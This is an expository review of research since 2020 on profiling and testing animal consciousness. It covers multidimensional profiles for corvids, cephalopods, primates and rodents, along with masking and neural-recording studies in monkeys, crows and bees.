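The pain scores for crabs, octopuses and insects grade the evidence that an animal can suffer at all, without describing how its experience differs from another animal's. Since 2020, many researchers have stopped trying to describe such differences by ranking species from less to more conscious.

The idea of a ranking came partly from medicine. Doctors use a scale that runs from coma through deep and light sleep to full wakefulness. Pennartz and colleagues based their planned graded score for animals on a similar hospital scale. Critics had begun to argue that even patients differ in several ways at once, so a single scale leaves out a lot. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) extended this criticism to animals, whose experiences probably vary more than those of patients. An elephant, for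 example, is likely to have much richer experiences of smell than a person but less detailed visual ones. Anyone who asks which of the two is more conscious has to specify whether they mean smell or vision. Birch and colleagues therefore proposed a consciousness profile for each species, with five dimensions.

A profile mostly assumes an answer to the distribution question. In *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) openly assume that corvids (the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies) are conscious, and ask what their experience is like.

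### The five dimensions

Perceptual richness is the amount of detail in what an animal consciously perceives. It depends on how much the animal takes in at once, how small a difference it notices and how well it sorts things into categories. Researchers have to assess it separately for each sense. An experimenter can reward an animal for responding to one stimulus but not another, then make the two more alike until the animal can no longer tell them apart. This measures discrimination, but people with blindsight can discriminate between things they say they cannot see. Birch and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the perception is conscious, such as learning to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time.

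Evaluative richness concerns good and bad feelings. An animal scores higher if it weighs many things at once and registers small changes in them. In a 1998 experiment by Balasko and Cabanac, rats entered a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and they tolerated lower temperatures for a sweeter drink. To do this, a rat has to compare taste with air temperature. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs, but as of 2020 nobody had compared how finely different species make them.

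Unity is the degree to which an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. After surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, a person may name a picture shown on the right while their left hand draws a different picture shown on the left. Birds have no corpus callosum, so experimenters have trained pigeons to respond to a stimulus seen with one eye, then tested them with the other. The learning carried over when the stimulus was in the lower frontal part of the visual field, which guides pecking, but hardly ever when it was in the upper or side parts. These results show what information each half of the brain can use, but not whether a pigeon has two points of view.

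Temporality is unity over time. Over less than a second, it concerns whether experience flows or comes in fragments. If a red dot and then a green dot flash in different places, people see one dot that moves and changes colour halfway. Birch and colleagues suggest training animals to respond differently to moving and separate dots, and to dots that do or do not change colour on the way. The experimenter would then flash two dots with shorter and shorter gaps and see whether the animal's response switches. Veit and colleagues report that pigeons treat a series of still images of black or white strips as one strip that moves and changes colour. Over longer periods, temporality includes reliving the past and imagining the future.

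Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the rest of the world. The simplest form is the ability to distinguish the effects of one's own movements from outside events. A more advanced form is awareness of one's body as a lasting object, which the mirror test may measure. The most advanced is awareness of oneself as one subject of experience among others. In a 2019 study of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, some of the apes had learned from experience that they could not see through a barrier. Only those apes expected another individual not to see what was behind it.

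Birch and colleagues require the dimensions to be conceptually distinct, but not statistically independent. For example, an animal could have a continuous stream of experience without being aware of itself as the subject of that experience, or be aware of itself as the subject of disconnected moments. Species with better memories may still tend to have a richer sense of self, and Birch and colleagues would regard that as a discovery.

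### Corvids compared with octopuses and cuttlefish

The table compares corvids with cephalopods on each dimension, using the evidence that Birch and colleagues and Veit and colleagues collected.

| Dimension | Corvids | Octopuses and cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Colour and ultraviolet vision, keen hearing; ravens can find fish by smell | Colour-blind, but sensitive to polarised light; suckers that can taste what they touch |
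| Evaluative richness | Play; ravens' moods seem to spread to other ravens | Octopuses play with floating bottles; some evidence of pain |
| Unity | No corpus callosum; each eye favours different tasks | Cuttlefish combine both eyes to judge depth; octopus arms work partly on their own |
| Temporality | Jays remember what they hid, where and when, and store food for later needs | Cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and when, and eat less crab if they expect shrimp |
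| Selfhood | Magpies have passed a mirror test; jays that have stolen food guard their own stores better | No convincing evidence of self-recognition; camouflage may require some grasp of how they look |

The two groups look most alike in temporality. In one experiment, scrub jays learned that one room always had breakfast and another never did. When they had food to hide, they put it in the room without breakfast. Researchers who repeated the experiment with Canada jays did not get the same result. Cuttlefish can remember whether they saw or smelled an earlier item, which Birch and colleagues consider suggestive of conscious recall.

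The evidence for planning is stronger in New Caledonian crows than in cuttlefish. Boeckle and colleagues included researchers on both sides of the dispute over whether only people can imagine the future, and registered their experiment in advance. The crows first learned to get food from three devices, one with a stick, one with a hook and one with a stone. They then practised a sequence with the stick device alone. They saw the device, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and returned with it after another ten minutes. In the test, they saw the hook or stone device instead. To succeed, they had to remember which device they had seen and pass over the stick, which had brought them the most food. Veit and colleagues count this as evidence that crows can plan for specific events. Crows could perhaps plan this way without picturing the event. Cuttlefish have not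 been given a comparable test.

The comparison is least certain for unity. Birch and colleagues conjecture from anatomy that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, and more unified in birds than in cephalopods. They ask whether an octopus might have nine points of view. Veit and colleagues accept much the same anatomy but think the comparison between birds and split-brain patients goes too far, because the lower regions of a bird's brain are connected. They suggest that corvids have partly unified experience, which could help a bird that looks for food with one eye and for predators with the other.

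The most surprising gap is in the evaluative evidence for corvids. Veit and colleagues discuss only one trade-off study, an observation of wild birds at carcasses. Members of less dominant species were more likely to leave cover to feed, perhaps because they were hungrier. Other evidence comes from tests of how an animal responds to an ambiguous signal. Ravens became more pessimistic after watching a companion in a bad mood, and New Caledonian crows became more optimistic after using tools. But researchers designed such tests to assess welfare and have not examined the mental processes behind the results.

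Birch and colleagues published a diagram of profiles for elephants, corvids and cephalopods, but described it as conjecture. Five years later, Veit and colleagues still did not give corvids numerical scores, because the framework had no criteria for high or low scores.

### Dung and Newen's ten dimensions

Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, score each dimension as absent (0), weak (1), moderate (2) or strong (3). They also distinguish between using a test to judge whether an animal is conscious and using it to judge what the animal's experience is like, which the five-dimension framework tended to conflate. Fine discrimination is poor evidence that an animal feels anything, but if the animal is conscious, it is good evidence of how detailed its perception is. Learning to link stimuli separated by a gap in time is better evidence of consciousness but reveals little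 about what the experience is like.

Their ten dimensions fall into three groups: experience of the world, experience of oneself, and ways of processing information. The table has twelve rows because they score unity at one moment separately from unity over time.

| Dimension | Example of a test | Indicator | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Telling similar stimuli apart | Weak | 3 | 3 |
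| Evaluative richness | Trading one need against another | Weak | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | Pain behaviour together with brain evidence | Strong | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world, at one moment | Learning with one eye, responding with the other | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the world, over time | Seeing apparent motion | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self, at one moment | Mirror test | Strong | 3 | 0 |
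| Unity of the self, over time | Memory for events; planning | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| Agency | Waiting for a better reward | Strong | 3 | 2 |
| Ownership of the body | Rubber-hand illusion | Strong | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | Tool use; inference | Weak | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | Learning across a gap; imitation | Weak | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | Sorting by general concepts | Weak | 3 | 3 |

Clear evidence for one strong indicator counts as strong evidence that an animal is conscious, and clear evidence for several counts as compelling. A single weak indicator is inconclusive, but many weak indicators present to a high degree count as intermediate evidence. Missing indicators do not count as strong evidence that an animal is unconscious.

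The division into strong and weak indicators is open to dispute. Dung and Newen call an indicator strong if consciousness seems to make the ability possible or improve it. They count waiting for a better reward as strong because they take it as a sign that the animal experiences its actions as its own. But an animal might wait because its brain gives the later reward a higher value, without any sense of being in control. At least some human experiments link learning across a gap to awareness, but Dung and Newen call it a weak indicator because they think people can learn the association unconsciously and may need awareness only to learn how long the gap lasts. They do not apply the same standard to memory for events, which they call strong even though they concede that no human experiment shows that the version tested in animals requires consciousness.

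They defend the looser standard because tests copied from human experiments could miss forms of consciousness that people lack. Under their "species-sensitive" approach, a test can count if more general evidence connects the ability being tested with consciousness, even if nobody has run the same experiment on people. In *All animals are conscious in their own way*, Kaufmann (2024) places their approach between the search for markers and Kristin Andrews's proposal to assume that all animals are conscious.

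Researchers can therefore use different tests for one dimension in different species. To study body ownership in people, they stroke a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand together until the rubber hand seems to belong to the person. The version for mice uses a rubber tail. Primates and rodents both score 2 for ownership, but on different evidence. Primates score 2 because they distinguish their bodies from their surroundings, but they don't score 3 because the evidence that they experience the rubber-hand illusion is weak. The score for rodents rests on the rubber-tail experiment alone. Both illusions show that touch and sight can mislead the brain about what belongs to the body. It is less clear that a tail matters to a mouse the way a hand matters to a monkey, or that the same score means the same experience.

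Dung and Newen still allow some ranking. If one species scores higher than another on every dimension, they say the two profiles may belong to one family, with one a stronger version of the other. The profiles belong to different families if each species scores higher on at least one dimension. Rodents never score above primates, so Dung and Newen tentatively conclude that primates have, in a meaningful sense, a "higher level" of consciousness.

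That result depends on how finely they divide the dimensions. Because they started from human consciousness, people score highly on all ten. To compare people with dogs, they suggest splitting perceptual richness into five senses. Dogs would then score higher than people on smell, so the two profiles would cross without any new evidence about dogs.

### Irwin's matrix of ordinary behaviour

In *Symbolic representation by a two-dimensional matrix for profiling comparative animal behavior*, Irwin (2024) criticized most profiles for containing no data and relying on human abilities. He counted behaviours that animals perform without training. Volitional behaviour meant movement that looked deliberate, such as a monkey jumping to another branch. Interactive behaviour was any contact with another animal or reaction to one. Self-directed behaviour included grooming, scratching and eating.

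He measured each kind in three ways, giving a matrix of nine numbers. Frequency is the percentage of one-minute intervals in which the behaviour occurred. Variety is the number of different actions or encounters. Dynamism is the number of times the animal started a new activity or resumed an old one.

Irwin watched most of the animals at a zoo and an aquarium in Denver, in four to six sessions per species, each usually about 15 minutes long. He also watched free-ranging chickens in Hawaii and geese on a lawn in Denver. These are some of his averages for volitional behaviour.

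| Animal | Minutes with volitional behaviour | Starts and restarts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spiny lobster | 83% | 84 |
| Cuttlefish | 42% | 28 |
| Newt | 83% | 130 |
| Chicken | 89% | 91 |
| Saddle-billed stork | 9% | 2 |
| Asian elephant | 74% | 60 |
| Colobus monkey | 58% | 47 |

Birds and mammals interacted more than the other animals. Chickens spent much of their time grooming, elephants had especially varied interactions, and newts and seahorses showed almost no self-directed behaviour. To compare two species, A and B, Irwin calculated the distance between their nine numbers:

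difference = √[(A₁ − B₁)² + (A₂ − B₂)² + … + (A₉ − B₉)²]

The lobster and the iguana had the most similar profiles, which differed by 22, and the elephant and the stork had the least similar, which differed by 148. Chickens and storks differed by 146, although both are birds. Irwin noted that the lobster, iguana and newt all forage alone, and concluded that a species' profile reflects its way of life more than its habitat.

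The distances also depend on the units, which affect how much weight each measure gets. Irwin reported dynamism per hour and some other counts per 15 minutes, so that the numbers would be of similar size and the diagrams clearer. Newts and monkeys differ by 83 volitional starts per hour, or about 21 per 15 minutes. With the shorter period, this difference would contribute only a sixteenth as much to the sum under the square root.

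Another reason for caution is that a single observer scored everything, so nobody knows whether another person would have agreed about which movements looked deliberate. Irwin's main comparisons also leave out about a third of the species he first watched, because their behaviour was too hard to classify or their results varied too much. He made exceptions for the cuttlefish, as the only cephalopod, and for the stork.

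The stork's low score also shows that the matrix records little when a bird stands motionless, whether it is resting or watching something closely.

Irwin treated the counts as proxies for experience, not measurements of it, because such behaviour goes with experience in people. The counts describe the behaviour of a lobster and a monkey in the same terms, which few other methods do. But someone who thinks lobsters feel nothing would expect the same counts. The link to consciousness depends on the observer classifying a lobster's walk as "volitional", and counting more walks cannot test that classification.

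### What makes two scores comparable

The same task can require different things of two species. Veit and colleagues give an example from research on chimpanzees. In the 1990s, Povinelli and his colleagues tested whether chimpanzees understood which person knew where food was and which was only guessing. The results suggested that they did not, though they could learn to tell the two apart over many trials. Critics pointed out that the tests used people, some with buckets over their heads, whereas wild chimpanzees do not normally deal with people, and compete for food instead of sharing information about it. In 2001, Hare and colleagues had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinates mostly took account of what their rival knew. They may have been responding to the rival's behaviour and not to its knowledge, but they could clearly do more than the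 first kind of test had shown.

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* makes this objection to trained laboratory tasks in general. Stress may also explain a poor result. The 2025 paper recommends that researchers record brain activity while animals behave as they normally would. For instance, they could compare how an animal's attention changes when it looks for food and when it watches for predators. They would also ask what the ability is for, how it develops in each individual and which related species have it. The paper adds that success at a laboratory task is not decisive either, because people can hold some information in working memory without being aware of it.

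Observations made outside experiments can change a profile considerably. Kaufmann (2021), in *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness*, argues that when apes show no spontaneous planning in an experiment, they may only lack motivation. Wild male orangutans give long calls that can indicate the direction they will travel the next day. A zoo chimpanzee called Santino collected stones, made discs out of concrete when he ran out, and hid them near the visitors' area to throw later. He was calm while he prepared and agitated only when he threw them, which suggests that he was not simply acting on his mood at the time. An experiment that gave an ape no reason to plan would not reveal such planning. But Santino is one animal, and observers could not vary his circumstances to rule out other explanations.

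Natural tasks can also make an animal look more capable than it is. Veit and colleagues point out that the corvid planning studies draw on highly specialised behaviour, such as hiding food. A jay may be able to plan its food stores without being able to plan anything else. Researchers cannot safely compare its score on such a task with that of an animal that had to solve an unfamiliar problem. They therefore often have to choose between a task that is fair to each species and one that is the same for all.

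Using several tasks for each dimension would help if they gave similar results, but they may not. Dolphins have a corpus callosum and birds don't, which suggests that dolphins have more unified experience. But dolphins, like various birds, can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and Birch and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of more than one stream of consciousness. If the two measures rank dolphins differently, averaging them into one score for unity would be misleading. Birch and colleagues allow for this and suggest splitting perceptual and evaluative richness into narrower dimensions if their components correlate poorly.

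It can even be unclear which result deserves the higher score. A person sees a flickering light as steady above about 60 flashes a second. The threshold is about 39 for a brown rat and 120 for a golden-mantled ground squirrel. Dung and Newen use this threshold as evidence of unity over time. At 100 flashes a second, the squirrel sees a flicker and the rat sees a steady light, so the squirrel's vision separates events more finely but the rat's is, if anything, more continuous. Dung and Newen give rodents as a group a score of 2, partly on this evidence.

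Scoring whole groups creates another problem, which they acknowledge. If one species passes only one test and a related species passes only another, the group can appear to pass both although no animal in it does. This may have happened with primates, which score 3 for unity of the self at one moment, partly because monkeys' brains respond to the space around their bodies and partly because some primate species pass the mirror test. Most monkeys tested do not pass it.

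Dung and Newen enter 0 when they find no evidence either way, to avoid attributing too much to animals. They expect scores to rise with more research. But a 0 can mean several things. Every species gets 0 for evaluative intensity because no method exists for comparing it. Rodents get 0 for unity of the self at one moment because they have not passed the mirror test and Dung and Newen know of no other relevant evidence. A reader who sees only the diagram could mistake both zeros for findings about the animals.

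Like the pain scores, the rule favours well-studied species. It would be more accurate to show a missing result as a range from 0 to 3. Many profiles would then overlap too much to rank the species, because the evidence does not support a ranking.

### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Even with perfect data, a single score would lose information. Suppose researchers could score a crow and an octopus from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, and got these invented results.

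| | Richness of touch | Unity | Temporality | Equal weights | Weights of 40%, 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Octopus | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the crow ranks higher. If touch counts for 40 per cent and the other two dimensions for 30 per cent each, the octopus does. If touch has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the crow scores 7.5 − 4.5*w* and the octopus 4 + 5*w*, so the octopus ranks higher when *w* is above about 0.37. The ranking changes even though nothing about either animal has changed. More accurate measurements would not reveal the right weight, because the weight reflects how much someone thinks touch should matter.

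Missing data can reverse the order again. If nobody had tested unity in octopuses and the researchers entered 0 for it, the octopus would score 5.1 with the second set of weights, below the crow's 5.7.

Reversals of this kind can happen only when each species scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. If a monkey scores at least as high as a rat on every dimension, no positive weights can put the rat ahead. The crow and the octopus are each ahead on some dimension, which is visible in their full profiles but not in their overall scores.

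People who set priorities may still need to weight the dimensions, and they can choose weights that suit their purpose. Someone deciding which animals most need protection from pain would probably give the most weight to how intense an animal's feelings are. Dung and Newen agree that this dimension has special ethical importance, but it is the only one on which they could not compare any species.

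## Testing animals for conscious and unconscious perception, 2020 to 2026

Consciousness profiles mostly describe animals that researchers already assume to be conscious. When that assumption is in doubt, researchers can look for signs that an animal perceives some things consciously and others unconsciously, as people do. People can do more with what they perceive consciously, so if an animal's abilities divide in the same way, it may have both kinds of perception too. Researchers do not have to say what consciousness is or which part of the brain produces it, as long as people can report which stimuli they experienced.

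### How much theory to start with

Birch set out this approach in 2020 as an alternative to two others. One is the theory-heavy method, in which researchers first develop a complete theory of human consciousness and then check which animals fit it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended this method in 1995 because humans are the only species whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts.

Birch objects that a theory based on healthy adults leaves unclear how much of the human arrangement an animal needs to be conscious. In people, the global workspace sends information to systems that include planning, speech and understanding other minds. An ape has no speech system to receive it. If a workspace without speech is still enough for consciousness, one that also lacks an understanding of other minds might be enough too. But if any network that spreads information is enough, some very simple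 robots are conscious. To find out which parts matter, researchers would already have to know which animals and which brain-damaged patients are conscious.

Less demanding theories, such as Merker's midbrain theory, apply to far more animals. But the evidence for them comes from people who cannot report their experiences, such as children with little cortex. Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness. The easier a condition is for animals to meet, the weaker the human evidence that meeting it is enough for consciousness.

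Researchers using a theory-neutral method collect similarities between animals and people without choosing a theory of consciousness. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that if pain causes a certain behaviour in people, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have reason to think otherwise. The exception is necessary because even a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can learn to avoid harm. But deciding what counts as such a reason requires a theory. Tye denies that the lack of a cortex counts, based on the same group of children that Merker relied on. If that evidence were good enough, it would support Merker's theory directly, and a neutral method would be unnecessary.

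A theory-light method starts from one general claim about what consciousness does and leaves the rest open. The boundary between theory-light and theory-neutral methods is not sharp. Mikhalevich classes unlimited associative learning as theory-neutral and sees little reason to trust it as a marker of consciousness without a theory behind it. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Birch co-wrote classes it as theory-light.

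### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch's general claim, the facilitation hypothesis, is that a cluster of mental abilities works better on a stimulus when someone perceives it consciously than when they perceive it unconsciously, all else being equal. This is an empirical claim rather than a definition of consciousness. It would be false if people could do everything with unconsciously perceived stimuli that they can do with consciously perceived ones, just as quickly and reliably, or if consciousness improved only their ability to report what they perceived.

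Birch proposed testing for three abilities besides speech. One is learning across a time gap, and the human evidence on this comes from people who learned both when to blink and which stimulus to blink at.

Another is rapid reversal learning, or quickly learning a new rule when the old one is reversed. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, then asked them to indicate which side of the screen a target appeared on. The arrowheads prompted responses in the direction they pointed, even when another display masked them. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned which side each one currently predicted, and changed their responses when the experimenters reversed the rule. The experiment tested learning within 100 trials, so it does not show whether people could learn the rule unconsciously over thousands.

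The evidence is weakest for learning that links different senses. In an illusion called the McGurk effect, watching a speaker's lips changes the syllable a person hears. Palmer and Ramsey found that the illusion vanished when they kept the lips out of awareness. Scott and colleagues later reported that people could learn to link sights with sounds when they perceived both unconsciously. The sounds were spoken names, and the experimenters excluded anyone who reported hearing a name. Birch replies that some of the remaining people may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name.

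The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says researchers should keep revising the list as new human evidence comes in. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If an ability turns out to work just as well unconsciously, researchers remove it from the list and keep the hypothesis. Only a long series of such results would count strongly against the hypothesis.

Birch wants a cluster of abilities because any one of them might be possible without consciousness, even if people use consciousness for it. He uses the abilities as markers of consciousness, much as doctors use symptoms as signs of a disease. The abilities should also appear and disappear together within one experiment, as an animal grows up and ages, and across species.

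The most important test is to mask a stimulus, which in people seems to prevent the abilities in the cluster while leaving simpler learning intact. An experimenter could look for a way to present a stimulus that has the same selective effect on a bee. A bee cannot say whether it saw the stimulus, but Birch argues that this pattern would be evidence both that the mask had worked and that the abilities involve consciousness. If the mask prevented one ability but not the others, the abilities would not form a cluster in bees. If it also prevented simple learning, the bee might not have detected the stimulus at all.

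### Long and short cues in monkeys

An experiment on rhesus monkeys came close to this plan but used only one task. It used a method from research on people, in which conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects on behaviour. For instance, an experimenter shows someone the word "spice" and asks them to complete "spi" with a different word. People who consciously saw "spice" tend to avoid it and write a word such as "spike". If the word appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tend to write "spice", because they perceived it without knowing they should avoid it.

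Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, designed a version without words. According to Crump and Birch, the team tested four monkeys and 145 adult humans, who had to find a target on one side of a screen. Just before the target appeared, a cue flashed on the opposite side, so a subject who learned the rule could look away from the cue and find the target sooner. Some cues lasted 250 milliseconds and others only 17 or 33.

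A sudden flash attracts attention. Ben-Haim and colleagues expected people and monkeys who consciously saw the cue to learn to overcome this pull and use the rule. Cues they perceived unconsciously would still draw their attention to the wrong side, but they would not learn the rule from them. Long cues should therefore speed up responses and short ones slow them down, compared with cues that predicted nothing.

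Both species responded in this way, and people reported not seeing the short cues. Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys have two distinct modes of processing, and that the results "strongly support" human-like visual awareness in animals.

A long cue is also a stronger signal than a short one, and this difference in strength alone could produce opposite effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that any flash on the wrong side slows a monkey by 20 milliseconds, and that knowing the rule speeds it up in proportion to the strength of the cue. If it gains 50 milliseconds from a long cue and 5 from a short one, the monkey will be 30 milliseconds faster after long cues and 15 slower after short ones.

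Ben-Haim and colleagues tested this explanation in people. They told some participants about the short cues partway through the experiment. Many then reported seeing the cues and did nearly as well as people who saw long ones, although the cues were no stronger than before. In another version, people knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse when they reported not seeing it.

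These checks make signal strength an unlikely explanation in people, though being told about the cues may also have changed how closely they paid attention. Monkeys can't be told about the cues, so, as Crump and Birch point out, the argument assumes that what holds for people also holds for macaques. That assumption is reasonable because human and macaque brains are so similar. But the similarity already made it very likely that macaques are conscious, so the experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. The assumption would be much riskier for an octopus, and even in rats, masking does not reliably produce the human pattern.

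Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular. Only people's reports connect the pattern with awareness, so the test leads back to the original question of whether an animal that responds like a person also feels as a person does. LeDoux explains that reports matter because people can respond in words or in other ways to things they are conscious of, but cannot describe things they perceive unconsciously. An animal's responses are all non-verbal, so there is no comparable way to tell which of them are conscious.

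The monkeys might have responded in the same direction to long and short cues, and no definition of consciousness ruled that out in advance. The finding that they process the cues differently is therefore a real discovery, and "circular" is too strong a word for the experiment as a whole. Gutfreund's objection applies to the further conclusion that the difference is one of experience. That conclusion depends on extending a human result to another species, which Browning and Veit (2020) call the extrapolation problem in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*.

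### Faint squares and two crows

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert looked for a similar contrast in brain recordings from two trained carrion crows. Supporters of three theories interpret these recordings differently. On half the trials a grey square flashed on a screen, and on the other half the screen stayed blank. After two and a half seconds, a red or blue signal indicated how the crow should answer.

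| | Red signal | Blue signal |
|---|---|---|
| The crow saw a square | Move | Keep still |
| The crow saw no square | Keep still | Move |

The crow could not prepare its answer during the delay, because it did not yet know which rule applied. The birds learned the rules almost perfectly with clearly visible squares before the experimenters made the squares fainter.

Nieder and colleagues recorded 480 neurons in the crow's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. The activity of some neurons matched the crow's report, while others responded to the square's brightness whatever the crow reported. The researchers took the activity that matched the report as a marker of consciousness and concluded that sensory consciousness does not require a layered cortex.

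Ehret and Romand thought the timing supported this conclusion because the response to the square peaked after about 225 milliseconds, close to the brain wave that they associate with awareness in people. But this peak came from neurons that tracked brightness. Activity that matched the crow's choice came from different neurons and occurred later, between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds.

Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, also accepted the conclusion. He relied on the view that people need consciousness to attend to a stimulus in a way that lets them report it later. If crows also need consciousness for this, the neurons are a plausible marker, but the recordings alone cannot show that crows need it.

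Gutfreund objects mainly that the crows could have decided whether a square was present without experiencing anything. Researchers have found neural activity that matches such decisions in other species without claiming that it shows consciousness. Every animal also has to make choices based on uncertain information, and something in its nervous system must differ when it chooses differently. If such a difference showed consciousness, every animal would be conscious.

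Part of this problem comes from how Nieder and colleagues defined sensory consciousness, as subjective experience that an animal can access and report. They admitted that it was unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness. The experiment shows that crows can use information about a faint square, but it is evidence of experience only if their movements are already reports of experience.

One reply is that the task was too demanding for unconscious perception, because the crow had to keep track of what it had seen and then apply a rule. In people, linking events across a gap usually seems to require awareness. But the crows had completed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials. Travers and colleagues tested learning over only 100 trials, so their results do not rule out slow unconscious learning over tens of thousands. People can also stop a movement in response to a masked signal, which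 resembles keeping still in the crows' task.

In 2025, *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* reported that the activity of neurons in the same region varies with the colours and locations a crow is holding in memory, and with the location it is attending to. This makes the earlier recordings harder to interpret, because the activity that matched the crows' reports might reflect attention, or memory for a decision.

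Crump and Birch point out that researchers face this problem in people too. Some brain activity precedes an experience without producing it, and some follows the experience and helps a person act on it. Both kinds can correlate with what people report. Crump and Birch conclude that recording neurons cannot replace studying behaviour, because researchers first need behaviour that they have good reason to treat as a report.

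They suggest making the crow's report more flexible. The rule could require the bird to combine several features, such as colour and shape, which people find difficult with stimuli they do not consciously see. The experimenter could also train an animal to report an object by sight and then unexpectedly test the animal by touch. Success would be harder to explain as a drilled response.

### The same threshold in different tasks

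Crump and Birch also propose a way to deal with signal strength that does not rely on an animal's similarity to people. An experimenter would show a cue for many durations and look for a sudden change in performance. If bees' performance jumped once the cue lasted about 50 milliseconds, the experimenter would check whether the same threshold appears when bees reverse a learned rule, link two senses or learn across a time gap. If it did, a sceptic could still say that longer cues are simply stronger, but would have to explain why performance changes at the same duration in such different tasks.

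A shared threshold might also arise early in vision. If signals from shorter cues never got much beyond the eye, the animal would fail every task below the same threshold. The experimenter would therefore need to show that simple learning still works with those cues, as it seems to in people.

The evidence would be strong, but collecting it would take a lot of work. Researchers would have to adapt masking to the animal's eyes and then train the animal on several difficult tasks. Crump and Birch doubt that snails, earthworms or sea slugs have enough abilities for the method to work. If such an animal failed the tasks, nobody could tell whether it lacked consciousness or only the abilities they require.

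Brain recordings could then strengthen or weaken the case. If clearly visible cues set off feedback between brain areas in people, but signals only travelled forward in another species, the animal might have conscious perception without feedback, or it might have two forms of unconscious processing that resemble the human division. If several distantly related species showed the behavioural pattern without any system for spreading information through the brain, that would be evidence against the workspace theory.

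### Rodents, reptiles and bees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other methods that researchers have used in both macaques and people. One shows a different image to each eye, so that what a person sees alternates between them. Another uses the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two items that appear in quick succession. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has successfully transferred such methods to rodents, whose eyes are specialised for detecting motion in dim light. Nobody has yet adapted the work on crows for reptiles either.

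Birch (2021) wrote in *The hatching of consciousness* that researchers had some idea how to separate conscious from unconscious vision in humans and other primates, but "no grip" on how to do it in other animals. By late 2025, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, results from some tasks, including those with cues like the ones in the monkey experiment, were still unclear outside mammals and birds.

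Bees have shown some of the abilities in Birch's cluster. The table lists the evidence he and Crump collected. When Birch reviewed the evidence in 2020, nobody had tested whether masking affects any of these abilities in bees.

| Ability | What bees did | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning across a gap | Honeybees linked a smell with sugar that came about five seconds later | Whether the smell had gone, and whether the bees learned how long the gap was |
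| Rapid reversal learning | Bees switched colours within 100 trials when the rewards switched | Honeybees seem to get worse over repeated reversals, while bumblebees may improve |
| Linking different senses | Bumblebees that learned a pattern by smell preferred the same pattern by sight | How far they learned the link or were born with it |

The result for the time gap is weaker than it looks, because the human evidence linked awareness to learning the length of the gap. Another experiment suggests that bumblebees can learn the length of an interval. They received sugar, then more sugar after 6, 12 or 36 seconds, and waited longer before sticking out their tongues when the interval was longer. But the first sugar was a reward, whereas the human experiments began with a neutral tone.

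In another test, bumblebees learned to approach either a sphere or a cube that they could see but not touch. In the dark, they spent more time on the shape that had brought a reward, so they had apparently recognised by touch a shape they knew only by sight. Researchers who looked for a similar transfer between temperature and vision did not find one.

Birch concluded that the evidence for consciousness in bees was growing but was still some way from making the case. The case would be much stronger if masking affected all three abilities in bees as it does in humans. It is also possible that no invertebrate has enough of the cluster for a strong case either way, which he admitted would be disappointing.

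### The marker method of 2025

*Evaluating animal consciousness*, an essay in *Science* by Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), defended a broader method that does not require masking. Sebo explained the steps in the *Scientific American* article *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*. Researchers begin with people, who can tell by introspection whether they feel pain or are only responding to harm unconsciously. They then identify behaviour and anatomy that go with the conscious cases, and look for broadly similar features in an animal. Finally, they estimate roughly how likely the animal is to be conscious from how many of these features they find.

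Many of the markers, such as tending wounds, are familiar from research on pain. Sebo also wants researchers to look for joy. Rats make high-pitched calls when they play or when someone tickles them, and bees roll balls for no obvious reward. An animal that readily explores unfamiliar things may be in an optimistic mood. Studies of joy avoid deliberately hurting an animal to test whether it feels pain. To study pain, researchers can use existing experiments or watch injured animals in the wild.

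The method is easier to apply than Birch's, but less strict, because it accepts many kinds of evidence. Testing the facilitation hypothesis requires comparing conscious and unconscious perception of the same stimulus. A marker may go with consciousness in people without depending on it. For example, people who tend a wound usually feel pain, but they might be able to tend it without feeling any. Each marker would be more informative if researchers had compared whether it occurs with conscious and with unconscious perception.

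Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, accepts that the method is arguably biased towards evidence for consciousness and towards forms of consciousness that resemble our own. Kristin Andrews had raised a related problem in *New paper in Mind & Language*, before the 2025 *Science* essay. She argued that the marker approach can also increase confidence that the nematode *C. elegans* is conscious. Researchers must then accept that the worm is conscious, reject the markers it meets or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chose the third option and argued that the question needs a secure theory. The *Science* essay makes the more modest claim that markers are evidence, which can raise the probability that a worm is conscious while leaving it low.

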